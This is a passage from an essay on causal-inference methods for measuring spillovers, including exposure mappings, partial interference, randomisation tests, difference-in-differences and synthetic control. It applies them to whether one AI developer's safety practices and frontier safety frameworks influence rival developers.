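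The same problem arises if exposure depends only on the leader, because all its followers become exposed on the same day. The evaluator would also have to decide who the leader is. One company may have the most capable model while another has the most customers, and the ranking may change between the adoption and the response. The leader itself could never be exposed, so the estimate would apply only to followers.

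Shared customers and shared candidates are more promising because rivals differ in how much they overlap with the adopter. A company that sells coding tools to the same businesses as the adopter should feel more pressure than one that mainly serves another market. The data are harder to get because developers usually keep their customer lists private, so the evaluator might have to survey businesses about which providers they use. The evaluator should measure the overlap before the adoption, because a new safeguard can cause customers to switch.

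Even with good data, this approach measures only the difference between more exposed and less exposed rivals. Suppose B shares 40% of its customers with the adopter and adds 3 weeks of testing, while C shares 10% and adds 1.5 weeks. A straight line through these two points rises by 0.05 weeks for each percentage point of overlap, and implies that a rival with no shared customers would have added 1 week. That week could be due to something unrelated to the adopter, such as a new law, or to a spillover that reached every rival, for example because they all read the adopter's policy. We can't tell from customer overlap whether the adopter caused 2 of B's 3 extra weeks, as in the first case, or all 3, as in the second.

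The straight line may also reflect similarities between companies. Developers that sell to the same customers probably make similar models and face similar demands from regulators. If an incident made business customers more cautious, B would lengthen its testing more than C would, even if the adopter had done nothing.

When a developer's policy has a competitor clause, the clause can guide the choice of mapping. Anthropic promises to try to match a competitor's better safeguard, so the relevant rival for that promise is the best one. It also promises to catch up if every competitor with a highly capable model can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, and there the relevant rival is the weakest. Suppose three such rivals score 4, 6 and 9 on a scale of safeguards, and the middle one improves to 8. The average rises, but the best and worst scores stay the same, so neither promise is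 closer to applying. An evaluator who used the average would expect a response the policy doesn't require.

The right mapping depends on the practice and on how it spreads. Competition for recruits may be strongest between a few pairs of companies, but a published policy is available to all of them. An evaluator could also count only adoptions within a developer's own group, such as companies in the same country, if the groups were separate enough.

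### When the mapping is wrong

Any of these mappings will leave out some influences. Sävje (2024), in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, argues that evaluators use mappings for two purposes that they should keep separate: defining an effect worth measuring, such as the effect of having a close rival adopt, and assuming that nothing outside the mapping matters. An evaluator can ask about close rivals without claiming that distant ones have no influence.

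On the ring, the question is then how much longer a developer tests, on average, when a neighbour adopts than when a more distant rival does. Sävje shows that the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is unbiased for this kind of effect no matter how wrong the mapping is, with any number of units, provided that the probabilities are known and positivity holds.

But this may not be the effect the evaluator wants. Suppose A's practice adds one week to its own testing, and each developer moves half as far as the rivals it watches (a response slope of 0.5). The table shows what happens if each developer responds to the average of its two neighbours, and if it responds to the average of all five rivals.

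| Change in weeks of testing | Responding to two neighbours | Responding to all five rivals |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.16 | +1.09 |
| B and F, next to A | +0.31 each | +0.18 each |
| C and E, two steps away | +0.09 each | +0.18 each |
| D, three steps away | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| All six developers | +2.00 | +2.00 |
| Estimate: A's neighbours minus the rest | +0.24 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, the evaluator is wrong about who responds to whom and so finds no spillover, although A's practice added 0.91 weeks of testing across its rivals. The practice reached all of them equally, and the comparison can detect only differences between them.

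In the left-hand column, the evaluator has the correct network, but the estimate is still too low, at 0.24 instead of 0.31. C doesn't respond to A directly, but it responds to B, which responds to A. *Causal Inference Under Approximate Neighborhood Interference* (Leung, 2019) allows for this kind of indirect influence, as long as it becomes negligible with enough distance. On the ring, the effect falls from 0.31 to 0.09 to 0.04. Leung proves that the standard estimator becomes accurate in large networks even if the mapping ignores these distant effects.

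This is useful for a school with hundreds of students, most of whom aren't friends, but much less so for AI developers. The proof requires units to receive their treatments independently and most of them to be far apart in the network, which rules out a network where everyone is connected to everyone else. On a ring of six, no unit is more than three steps from any other, and a dozen companies that read each other's policies are all one step apart.

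Sävje's result for large samples requires that the mapping isn't wrong in the same way for most units at once, though it doesn't depend on a particular network. In one of Sävje's examples, an experiment in a large market, a single customer's purchases affect everyone else through the price, but the effect is negligible "unless the customer or firm is large". Frontier developers are large firms in this sense. Sävje also warns about markets with more than one possible equilibrium, since a treatment that moves the market between equilibria changes everybody's behaviour together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two developers, racing and pacing can both be equilibria at the same level of risk. If one company's restraint moved its rivals from racing to pacing, a mapping based on close rivals would miss most of the effect.

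A wrong mapping can even reverse the sign of an estimate. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects Using Exposure Contrasts* (Leung, 2024) gives an example with groups of four units, where only unit 1 has nonzero outcomes. When unit 1 and one of its neighbours are treated, treating a second neighbour always improves unit 1's outcome, but neighbour 4 has more influence than neighbours 2 and 3. The experiment always treats unit 1, together with either neighbours 2 and 3 or neighbour 4 alone. Unit 1's outcome is 1.5 in the first case and 2 in the second. An evaluator who only counted treated neighbours would wrongly conclude that treating a second neighbour lowers unit 1's outcome.

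This reversal requires a mapping that leaves something out and treatments that are related across units. The six-developer experiment has both, because if A adopts, nobody else does. Suppose A's neighbours add 1 week of testing and its more distant rivals add 2. This could happen if close competitors wanted to copy A but also saw a chance to win its customers. The evaluator would estimate a spillover of 1 − 2 = −1 week and might conclude that A's practice had made rivals less careful, when all five had become more careful.

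Leung shows that the sign is reliable for mappings that count adopters if units receive their treatments independently of one another, given the characteristics the evaluator has controlled for. This condition can hold when companies decide without seeing each other's choices, but it is unlikely to hold for AI developers, which often publish their policies after reading their rivals'.

Auerbach, Auerbach and Tabord-Meehan (2024), in *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking*, are more sceptical than Sävje about estimates from a wrong mapping. They imagine a city that randomly assigns extra police officers to some blocks, causing some criminals to move to other blocks, much as people who misuse AI might move to a less protected model. If the evaluator is wrong about which blocks affect each other, the estimated spillover can be almost any size, and either positive or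 negative.

Auerbach and colleagues describe two situations in which such an estimate would still be useful. The first is testing whether there is any spillover at all. This would work for the six developers in principle, because the estimate would be zero on average if A had no effect on its rivals, but six possible adopters are too few for a convincing test. The second is when all the spillovers have the same sign, since the estimate will then have that sign too. This result doesn't hold for the six developers, because it assumes that each block has its own independent chance of getting an officer, whereas exactly one developer adopts. In the example above, every spillover was positive but the estimate was negative.

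An evaluator who is unsure which network is right can compare only the developers that every plausible network classifies the same way. Suppose that B and F are A's closest rivals for customers, but B and D are its closest rivals for staff. Both networks classify B as exposed and C and E as unexposed, so the evaluator could compare B with C and E. This protects against choosing the wrong one of the two networks, but it leaves only three companies to compare and can't detect an effect that reaches all three.

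More detailed mappings have a similar drawback. The evaluator could distinguish adoption by a neighbour from adoption by a rival two or three steps away, which would reduce the risk of missing a relevant kind of exposure. But on the ring, only one developer is three steps from A, so any estimate for that exposure would depend on a single company.

A correct mapping can also fail to answer a regulator's question. *Policy relevance of causal quantities in networks* (2025) concludes that averages based on exposures are often "a very limited guide to policy choice", even when the mapping is right. For example, *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Kenya in which researchers gave cash to half of the households in some villages. Three years later, those households were consuming $235 a month and their neighbours $188, compared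 with $217 in villages that received nothing. The transfers seem to have harmed the neighbours, but the experiment can't show what would happen if every household received one, because no village was in that situation.

The six-developer experiment has the same gap. Only one developer adopts the practice, so none has it at the same time as a rival. A law requiring the practice would put all six in that position, and the evaluator would have no observations of how they behave in it.

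## Partial interference: dividing developers into separate groups

If all of an adopter's rivals read its policy, an evaluator has no unexposed rival to compare them with. The evaluator could instead look for developers too far removed from the adopter to respond to its policy. This approach relies on *partial interference*, the assumption that units affect others in their own group but nobody outside it. The term goes back to Sobel's 2006 work. Researchers have since applied the assumption to villages, schools and households, which are often far enough apart to make it plausible, but it is much harder to defend for AI developers.

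### Randomising in two stages

In 2008, Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran showed how to use the assumption in an experiment. As Aronow and colleagues explain, the researcher first randomly chooses what share of each group to treat, then randomly chooses which members to treat. In a vaccine trial, for example, researchers might vaccinate half the people in some villages and nobody in the others.

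Let Y(1,s) be the average outcome of treated people in groups where a share s gets the treatment, and Y(0,s) the average outcome of untreated people in those groups. Then

Direct effect = Y(1,s) − Y(0,s)

Spillover effect = Y(0,s) − Y(0,0)

The direct effect is the difference in outcomes between vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same villages. The spillover effect is the difference between unvaccinated people in those villages and people in villages where nobody got the vaccine. Both random draws are necessary. If the researcher drew lots only within villages, every village would contain vaccinated people, and Y(0,0) would be missing. If the researcher vaccinated either everyone or no one in each village, the treated villages would have no unvaccinated people, and Y(0,s) would be missing.

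Unlike a mapping based on close rivals, this method doesn't require the researcher to know who influences whom inside a group, because it averages over all the ways of choosing which members to treat. The groups must still be drawn correctly.

### A job programme that worked partly at others' expense

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used this design to study a French programme in which private agencies offered intensive help to graduates under 30 who had been out of work for at least six months. Each participant had a caseworker who was supposed to meet them every week. The researchers suspected that participants might take jobs that other job seekers would otherwise have got.

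The researchers sorted 235 local employment areas into 47 sets of five similar ones. Within each set, they randomly assigned each area a different share of eligible job seekers who would get the offer: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose which job seekers would get it. Eight months later, a survey reached 21,431 people, and the main analysis covers the 11,806 who did not report having a job at the start. The table gives differences in the chance of having found work, in percentage points.

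| Comparison | Fixed-term contract of six months or more | Any long-term job |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect: offered help or not, in the same areas | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| Spillover effect: not offered help, in areas with the programme or without it | −1.3 | −2.1 |
| Offered help, compared with areas without the programme | +1.0 | +0.4 |

An evaluator who compared people within the same areas would conclude that the offer raised the chance of a long-term job by 2.5 percentage points. Most of that gap came from the people left out, who did worse than they would have without the programme. Misuse that moves from one developer to its rivals distorts a comparison between them in the same way.

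The evidence for displacement is weaker than it looks in the table. The −2.1 estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the −1.3 estimate isn't significant. Displacement was stronger among men, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain. It was also stronger in weak job markets and in occupations where graduates competed mainly with each other, as they had predicted from their economic model. They concluded that the programme created very few jobs for its cost. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs experiments on social policy, even the direct gains had disappeared after twelve months.

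Displacement should also have grown with the share of eligible graduates offered help, but the data could not show this. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so raising the share offered help from 25% to 75% treated less than 10 percentage points more of all young job seekers. If 235 areas were too few to show how a spillover varies with the amount of treatment, a dozen developers will not be enough.

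The experiment also depended on the areas being separate. Crépon and colleagues considered this reasonable because only 17% of the eligible young people who found a job in a given quarter had to move for it. They acknowledged that spillover between areas would make them underestimate displacement. To check, they dropped a region dominated by Lille, where areas with and without the programme were next to each other, and the results held up.

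### Possible boundaries between AI developers

An evaluator could try to separate developers by country, by whether they publish their models' weights, or by the products they sell.

| Boundary | Where it is most plausible | Links that cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Laws, some recruitment | Published policies, international commitments, foreign customers, misuse |
| Open or closed weights | Control over a model after release | Misuse, customers, developers that release both kinds |
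| Product market | Pressure from customers | Recruits, shared laws, developers that sell in several markets |

Dividing developers by country would leave the evaluator with only one usable group. Nine of the twelve developers that had published frameworks by December 2025 are American, if Google DeepMind is counted with its parent company. The other three, Naver, G42 and Cohere, are each the only one from their country, and a group with one member can't have a spillover inside it. Adding Chinese developers would provide a second group, but the two groups wouldn't be clearly separate. Z.ai signed the same Seoul commitments as the American companies, users can try a Chinese model when an American one refuses their request, and OpenAI's competitor clause has no exception for foreign rivals.

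**Open or closed weights.** Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Its developer can't monitor those users or add safeguards to their copies, so some practices make sense only for closed models. However, displaced misuse is most likely to cross this boundary, because someone blocked from misusing a closed model can download an open-weight model that nobody is monitoring. The boundary also works better for grouping models than for grouping companies, since OpenAI and Google have both released models of each kind.

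Developers could be grouped by product market, since a company that sells coding tools may not notice what a maker of companion chatbots promises its users. But the largest developers sell to programmers, offices and the general public, so they would belong to several groups. Amazon and Microsoft also sell other developers' models through their cloud services. Companies with different customers may still compete for the same researchers, and California's law classifies developers by computing power and revenue, regardless of what they sell.

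A boundary between groups may block one kind of spillover but not another. For instance, national borders might prevent companies in different countries from competing for the same staff without preventing misuse from moving between them. An evaluator who groups developers by country should therefore measure an outcome such as declined job offers rather than incident counts, which would also include the displaced misuse.

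### What a wrong boundary does to the estimate

In *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference*, Xu and Forastiere (2026) work out what happens when an evaluator assumes that influence reaches less far than it does. They study networks in which people respond to friends of friends as well as friends. An evaluator who ignores friends of friends gets an estimate averaged over whatever treatments they happened to receive. If those treatments are related to the treatments of direct friends, the estimate mixes the two influences.

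The same reasoning applies to a boundary between groups of developers. Suppose a developer tests its models for 2 weeks longer when another member of its group adopts a practice, and 1.5 weeks longer when a developer outside the group does. The evaluator assumes that nobody outside matters. The estimated spillover is then

2 + 1.5 × (p₁ − p₀)

where p₁ is the chance that an outsider has adopted the practice when someone in the group has, and p₀ is the chance when nobody in the group has.

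| How adoption in the two groups is related | p₁ | p₀ | Estimated spillover (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| The groups tend to adopt together | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Exactly one group has an adopter | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

When adoption is unrelated, the evaluator correctly estimates the spillover inside the group but leaves out the 1.5 weeks that cross the boundary. Developers that sign commitments at the same summit are closer to the case in the second row, where the estimate is too high.

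The last row describes an experiment that treats one of two groups. The untreated group is meant to show what happens without an adopter, but its developers respond to the adopter in the other group. If the adopter influenced both groups equally, the estimate would be zero even though every developer had responded.

Randomisation makes the two groups' adoptions unrelated only on average. Xu and Forastiere point out that the adoptions can still be related by chance in a small sample, and a handful of developers is a very small sample. Their method allows for distant influence within a cluster but assumes none between clusters. An evaluator who avoided that assumption by putting the whole industry in one cluster would have no second cluster to compare it with.

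### Counting the possible assignments

Even with a correct boundary, the evaluator has to show that a result is unlikely to be due to chance. A *randomisation test* does this without assuming a large sample. Suppose three of six developers, chosen by lot, adopt a practice. The evaluator tests the hypothesis that the practice has no effect on anyone, adopter or rival. If that is true, each developer would have had the same outcome whichever three were drawn, so the evaluator can calculate the difference in outcomes between adopters and non-adopters for every possible draw. The p-value is the share of draws that give a difference at least as large as the actual one.

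The p-value can't be smaller than one divided by the number of draws, because the actual draw is always among those counted. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers, takes the number of draws to be the number of ways to choose the treated units from the total, which gives the following limits.

| Who adopts the practice | Possible draws | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
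| One of two groups | 2 | 1/2 |
| One of twelve developers | 12 | 1/12 |
| Three of six developers | 20 | 1/20 |
| Two of twelve developers | 66 | 1/66 |
| Six of twelve developers | 924 | 1/924 |

If only one of two groups, or one of twelve developers, adopts a commitment, no result can reach the usual 5% significance level, however large the effect. If three of six adopt, the result can just reach it, but only if the three adopters have the three best outcomes. This is less likely if rivals copy the adopters.

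These limits apply when the evaluator predicted the direction of the effect. If half the units adopt, an evaluator who would also accept a difference in the opposite direction needs more draws, because swapping adopters and non-adopters gives a difference of the same size. The smallest p-value is then 1/10 when three of six units adopt, and 1 when one of two groups adopts.

Another test may help when each cluster supplies a lot of data. Hagemann (2018), in *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small*, reports that it performs well with as few as three treated and three untreated clusters. But the clusters have to be large, such as cities with thousands of residents. A developer that releases a few models a year doesn't provide that much data.

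### Testing for spillovers alone

A small p-value in the test above would mean that the practice affected at least one developer, but not necessarily a rival, since the adopters' own improvement could have produced the whole difference.

To test for spillovers alone, the evaluator has to allow for a direct effect. If A adopted the practice, the hypothesis of no spillovers doesn't imply what A would have done without it, so the evaluator can no longer fill in every developer's outcome for every draw. *Exact P-values for Network Interference* (Athey, Eckles and Imbens, 2015) solves this by testing only a few *focal units* and considering only the draws in which those units keep the treatment they actually had. If there are no spillovers, the focal units' outcomes are the same in all of these draws.

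In the earlier example, six developers form a ring and each responds only to its two neighbours. The evaluator picks D and E as focal units in advance. The lottery then chooses A, B and C to adopt the practice. D, which is next to C, tests its next model for 7 weeks, and E, which has no adopter beside it, tests for 5. The lottery had 20 possible results, but D and E are both non-adopters in only four of them. For each of these four, the evaluator calculates the testing time of the focal unit with an adopting neighbour minus that of the one without, and records zero if both have one.

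| Adopters | Focal developers next to an adopter | Difference (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (actual) | D | 7 − 5 = +2 |
| A, B and F | E | 5 − 7 = −2 |
| A, C and F | D and E | 0 |
| B, C and F | D and E | 0 |

The actual result is the largest of the four, so the p-value is 1/4. It would still be 1/4 if D had tested for 50 weeks. Adding F as a third focal unit would make the p-value always 1, because only the actual draw leaves D, E and F all without the practice. If every developer responded equally to all its rivals, D and E would have three adopting rivals in each of the four draws, so the evaluator would have nothing to compare.

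In *Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units*, Basse, Feller and Toulis (2017) choose focal units more efficiently. In a two-stage experiment that treats one person in some households and nobody in others, they pick one untreated person from each household. They then compare the actual result with the results they would get under every way of reassigning the "treated" label among households. In a study of school absences in Philadelphia, their test was about a third more powerful than earlier ones.

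With twelve developers, the test would still have very few assignments to compare. Suppose they form four separate groups of three, and a lottery gives two of the groups one adopter each. The lottery has 54 possible results, but the test uses one developer per group and compares only the six ways of choosing two groups out of four, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. To reach 1/20, the evaluator would need six separate pairs of developers, with an adopter in three of them. It is hard to imagine dividing the industry into six pairs in which each developer ignores everyone outside its pair.

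The evaluator also can't rely on the experiment to show that the groups were separate. A group boundary is a kind of exposure mapping, one in which only adoptions inside the group matter. *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* (Gao, Harshaw and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any test of whether an exposure mapping leaves anything out, the worst-case chance of rejecting a correct mapping and the worst-case chance of missing a wrong one add up to at least 1. No such test beats a coin toss on this measure, however much data the evaluator has.

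A test can be informative if the evaluator assumes beforehand that some kinds of influence are absent. Gao and colleagues give a test that distinguishes no interference from a model in which each unit responds to the average of its neighbours, much like the response slope. Their test becomes reliable only as the number of units grows.

If an evaluator tests for spillovers and goes back to a simple comparison when the test finds none, the later test may be invalid. Yanagi (2026) warns of this in *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* and offers a version of the later test that takes the earlier result into account. The problem is especially serious with few developers, because a spillover test whose smallest possible p-value is 1/4 will never find a spillover at the 5% level, even if there is one.

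### Experiments that developers might accept

Few developers would let a lottery decide whether they adopt a major safeguard, but they might let it decide when they publish a report or which of several planned safeguards they adopt first. Other experiments could vary what people hear about developers' practices without changing the practices themselves.

| What chance decides | What the experiment would identify | Who would have to agree |
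|---|---|---|
| When an audit or disclosure becomes public | Rivals' early response to the news | The developer and the auditor, or a regulator |
| Which safeguards a developer adds first | Whether rivals copy those sooner, and where misuse moves | The developer, and rivals that share misuse records |
| What business customers hear about a rival | Whether customers put pressure on a developer | The customers |
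| What staff hear about a rival | Whether the news changes what they propose | Their employer and the staff |

**Random timing.** Suppose an auditor has finished a report on A's safeguards and publishes it in a week chosen by lottery from the next 20. The evaluator counts the safety measures that A's rivals announce in the four weeks after publication and subtracts the number announced in the four weeks before. They then repeat the calculation for the other 19 weeks. If the report has no effect on rivals, the result for the actual week should look like the others. With 20 possible weeks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20. This method works even if every rival reads the report, because the evaluator compares weeks, not companies. A random date also makes it unlikely that a new law or an incident will coincide with publication.

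More reports would allow a stronger test. If six developers each have a report with its own random date, the evaluator can hold B's date fixed and compare B's record with the dates of the other five, which can be combined in 20^5, or 3.2 million, ways. The number of possible p-values then no longer limits the test, but rivals must still respond strongly enough for the test to detect it.

*Randomization inference on cell effects under absorbing treatment onset* (Chen, 2026) studies experiments with random starting dates and few units. The power of the tests depends mainly on how many starting dates were possible, and a longer record adds little. Chen assumes that units don't affect each other, so this result is only a guide here, but it suggests that an evaluator should ask for a wide choice of starting dates before asking for years of data.

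This experiment would measure only the effect of news about A's practice, since A may have adopted the practice long before. It would also miss any response that takes longer than four weeks or that began when rivals heard a report was coming. A and the auditor would have to accept a delay of up to 20 weeks, with an exception for urgent dangers. A publicly traded developer would first need to check its duties to investors. A regulator could run a similar experiment by auditing developers in random order, if the law allowed it.

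A developer that plans to block six new kinds of harmful request, but can't build all the safeguards at once, could randomly choose three to block in January and leave the other three until July. An evaluator would test rivals' models on all six every month. If the rivals began refusing the January requests sooner than the July ones, that would be evidence of copying. There are 20 ways to choose three out of six, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/20. With ten kinds of request split into two groups of five, it would be 1/252.

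Here the kinds of request serve as the separate groups. The evaluator has to assume that A's blocking of one kind doesn't affect what rivals do about another. That could fail if a rival moved staff from one safeguard to copy a different one. The experiment would also miss a response that affects all six kinds equally, such as an earlier release. The experiment's great advantage is that only A has to agree to it, because outsiders can test rivals' public models. If rivals also shared their records of attempted misuse, the evaluator could see whether the requests blocked in January had moved to them.

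To measure displaced misuse, A could switch a safeguard on and off. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) develops tests for such experiments, which often have only a few blocks of time. If the safeguard is on in four of eight two-week blocks, there are 70 possible schedules. People who leave for a rival while the safeguard is on may not come back when it is off, and the paper provides a test for such lasting effects. A should try this only with minor misuse, such as spam, where two weeks without the safeguard would do little harm.

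Experiments on customers can be much larger than experiments on developers. An evaluator could recruit businesses that buy AI services, tell a random half of them, truthfully, that developer A has adopted a practice and its rival B hasn't, and record how many in each half ask B about the practice or move to A. If 20% of the businesses that aren't told ask B about it, about 1,100 businesses in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% among those that are told. Neither A nor B would have to agree to the experiment. The result would show whether the practice gives customers a reason to press B, but not whether B would adopt the practice in response.

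A similar experiment with job candidates could test one step in Amodei's account of how recruits spread good practices. The evaluator would tell some candidates, but not others, which companies have the practice, then compare the share of each group that accepts an offer from B.

An experiment inside B could get closer to its actual decisions. B might brief some of its staff on A's practice and record whether they propose adopting it. Briefed staff would talk to their colleagues, so the two-stage design fits well here. B could choose at random which teams get no briefing and which have half their members briefed, and compare the unbriefed people in the two kinds of team. Teams that rarely work together are more plausible as separate groups than companies that constantly watch each other. B's management would have to allow the study and let the evaluator see internal proposals, and the staff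 would have to consent.

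## Before-and-after comparisons when one developer moves first

Without random assignment, an evaluator has to study what developers have already done. The spread of frontier safety frameworks is an obvious case because one company clearly moved first and most of the dates are public.

### How the frameworks spread

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework |
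| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a beta version of its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments |
| Mid-2024 | Naver and Magic publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft publish frameworks, and xAI publishes a draft |
| July 2025 | The European Union publishes its code of practice |
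| August 2025 | xAI publishes a fuller framework |
| December 2025 | METR counts twelve frameworks, including NVIDIA's |
| 1 January 2026 | California starts requiring frameworks from large developers |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's law takes effect |

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its policy "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards". As evidence, it said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". The gap was three months for OpenAI and eight for Google DeepMind.

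These dates support the claim only if each company published sooner, or published something stronger, than it would have without Anthropic's policy. The order of events doesn't establish either. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea of these policies. If they pitched it to several companies, OpenAI might have written a framework even if Anthropic had turned them down. OpenAI's framework also came just three months after Anthropic's policy, and drafting and approval take time, so an evaluator would want to know whether OpenAI began work before September.

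The Seoul commitments could also explain when Google DeepMind published its framework, since the companies signed them four days later. In the current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a footnote on the work that informed it links to Anthropic's policy updates, but also to a British government guide, METR, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum.

Anthropic's influence is hardest to detect in the frameworks from February 2025, which was the deadline for the Seoul commitments. Meta wrote in its framework that it was acting in line with those commitments. xAI's first draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to the Midas Project, so the company was probably trying to meet the deadline. It published a more complete version six months later. Anthropic could still deserve some credit if governments would not have asked for frameworks without an existing example, but the dates can't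 show whether that is true.

The content of the frameworks is better evidence. If many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's, as Williams and Freund say, they weren't all simply responding to the same summit. But a company can copy the structure of a document it was going to write anyway.

The measured size of the effect also depends on when the evaluator checks. Suppose OpenAI would have published its framework in May 2024 without Anthropic's policy. The policy then led OpenAI to publish five months earlier, but an evaluator who checked only in June 2024 would find no effect.

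### Difference-in-differences

The usual way to go beyond dates is *difference-in-differences*, the method behind the earlier comparison of developers A and B. Let t be the change that every developer would have made anyway, d the adoption's effect on the adopter, and s its average effect on the comparison group. The estimate is

(t + d) − (t + s) = d − s

The method assumes that the trend, t, is the same for both groups, which economists call parallel trends. If that holds, t cancels out and the evaluator gets d − s, the effect on the adopter minus the spillover. More data would make this figure more precise but would not separate d from s.

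Suppose a developer has four rivals, only two of which compete with it closely. Before it adopts a safety commitment, all five companies test new models for 4 weeks.

| | Weeks before | Weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| Each close rival | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Each distant rival | 4 | 5 | +1 |

The four rivals add 2 weeks on average, so the standard estimate is 6 − 2 = 4 weeks. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (Kyle Butts, 2021) proposes a correction for cases where treating one place affects its neighbours. The evaluator estimates t using only untreated units too far from the treatment to be affected by it. In the example t is 1 week, so the effect on the adopter is 5 weeks and the spillover on each close rival is 2 weeks. The standard estimate was too low by 1 week, which is the average spillover across all four rivals.

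This works only if the adoption had no effect on the distant rivals. If it added half a week to their testing, t is really 0.5, the effect on the adopter is 5.5 and the spillover on close rivals is 2.5. Both estimates are then half a week too low, and a reader could not detect the error from the table.

An evaluator who can't rule out an effect on distant rivals could estimate bounds on its size. If they assume that distant rivals did not cut their testing in response, and responded at most half as much as close rivals, then the effect on distant rivals is between 0 and 2 weeks, because close rivals added 2 weeks more than distant ones. The effect on close rivals is then between 2 and 4 weeks, and the effect on the adopter is between 5 and 7. These ranges are wide, but they rest on assumptions that people who know the industry could debate.

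Tobias Berg, Markus Reisinger and Daniel Streitz take a different approach in *Spillover Effects in Empirical Corporate Finance* (2021). They consider companies in separate groups, such as regions or industries, where the spillover depends on the share of companies in the group that receive the treatment. Their regression is

Y = β₀ + β₁D + β₂(D × share) + β₃((1 − D) × share)

where D is 1 for a treated company and 0 for an untreated one. β₃ measures the spillover on untreated companies, and β₂ measures the spillover on treated ones, which may differ. For example, a developer that already has a safeguard may gain little when a rival adopts it too.

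The evaluator estimates β₃ by comparing untreated companies across groups with different shares of treated companies. β₀ is the outcome in a group with no treated companies, so estimating it requires either such a group or a way to extrapolate to one. Frontier developers are close to a single group, so an evaluator could estimate only the sum of β₀ and the spillover.

Both repairs therefore need companies that the adopter doesn't affect but that resemble frontier developers closely enough to have the same trend. A firm that makes software for reading X-rays may pay no attention to Anthropic's policy, but it faces different customers, regulators and risks. The companies most likely to share Anthropic's trend, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are also the most likely to read its policies.

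### Synthetic control

When there is only one adopter, researchers often use *synthetic control*. They weight the rivals, rather than taking a simple average, so that the weighted average follows the adopter's record as closely as possible before the adoption. The estimated effect is the gap between the adopter and that weighted average afterwards.

Spillovers bias this estimate too, because the weighted average includes each rival's response. The bias can be worse than in a simple average, since the method gives the most weight to rivals whose records look most like the adopter's, and these may be the adopter's closest competitors.

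In *The Inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024), Roberta Di Stefano and Giovanni Mellace show how to keep an affected unit in the comparison group by building a synthetic version of it as well and solving for both effects together. They use this method to study the effect of German reunification on West Germany's economy while allowing for an effect on Austria, a natural part of any comparison group.

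Suppose adopter A's synthetic version is half rival B and half company C, which ignores them both. B's synthetic version is half A and half C. Adopting the practice adds 5 weeks to A's testing and 2 weeks to B's. The evaluator sees these gaps:

Gap at A = 5 − ½ × 2 = 4 weeks

Gap at B = 2 − ½ × 5 = −0.5 weeks

Read separately, the gaps suggest that A gained 4 weeks and B lost half a week. But the evaluator knows the weights, so they have two equations with two unknowns:

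d − ½s = 4

s − ½d = −0.5

The solution is d = 5 and s = 2, the true effects. Without C, there would be no unique solution, because A's synthetic version would be B and B's would be A. The gaps would then be d − s = 3 and s − d = −3, which are the same equation with the signs reversed.

Jianfei Cao and Connor Dowd, in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019), build a synthetic version of every unit. Their method estimates the size of the spillovers, but the evaluator must specify the pattern in advance, for instance that spillovers are equal for a certain set of units or decline with distance. If an adoption affected all rivals equally, the method would fail for the same reason as the example without C. The weights for each company add up to 1, so a change that reached every rival would raise all their synthetic versions by the same amount, and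 the evaluator would again learn only d − s.

Synthetic control is hard to apply to the spread of frameworks because no developer had one before September 2023. Every developer's record up to then is all zeros, so any weighted average of the other developers would match Anthropic's perfectly. The evaluator would need an outcome that varied before 2023 and was measured the same way for several years, such as weeks of testing or the share of harmful requests that models refused. Even then, with one adopter among twelve developers, the usual placebo test can't give a p-value below 1/12.

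### Models of adoption timing

An evaluator could also model when each company publishes its framework. A simple version is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βn(t))

where h(t) is the chance that a company without a framework publishes one in month t, n(t) is the number of rivals that already have one, and h₀(t) is what the chance would be if no rival did. If β is positive, each new framework makes the next one more likely.

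The result depends almost entirely on h₀. If the evaluator assumes h₀ is constant, the model can attribute the burst in February 2025, when at least six companies published something, only to the several others that had published before them. The estimate would then show strong contagion even if all six were only meeting the Seoul deadline. If the evaluator lets h₀ vary from month to month, h₀ can account for the whole burst without any contribution from β, since every company without a framework had the same number of rivals with one.

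Adding the Seoul commitments to the model doesn't help, because all twelve companies that published a framework also signed the commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't sign, and the Future of Life Institute had found no framework at either by June 2026. The commitments may have caused companies to publish, or the companies willing to sign may have been the ones willing to publish anyway.

The data must also include companies that never published a framework. Of the twenty companies that eventually signed, twelve had published one by December 2025. Leaving out the other eight would overstate how much one company's framework led others to publish their own.

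### The reflection problem

With all these methods, it is hard to tell influence from coincidence. Charles Manski illustrated the difficulty with a mirror in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects: The Reflection Problem* (1993). Someone who sees a person and their reflection move together, but doesn't know how mirrors work, can't tell whether the reflection causes the person's movements or follows them.

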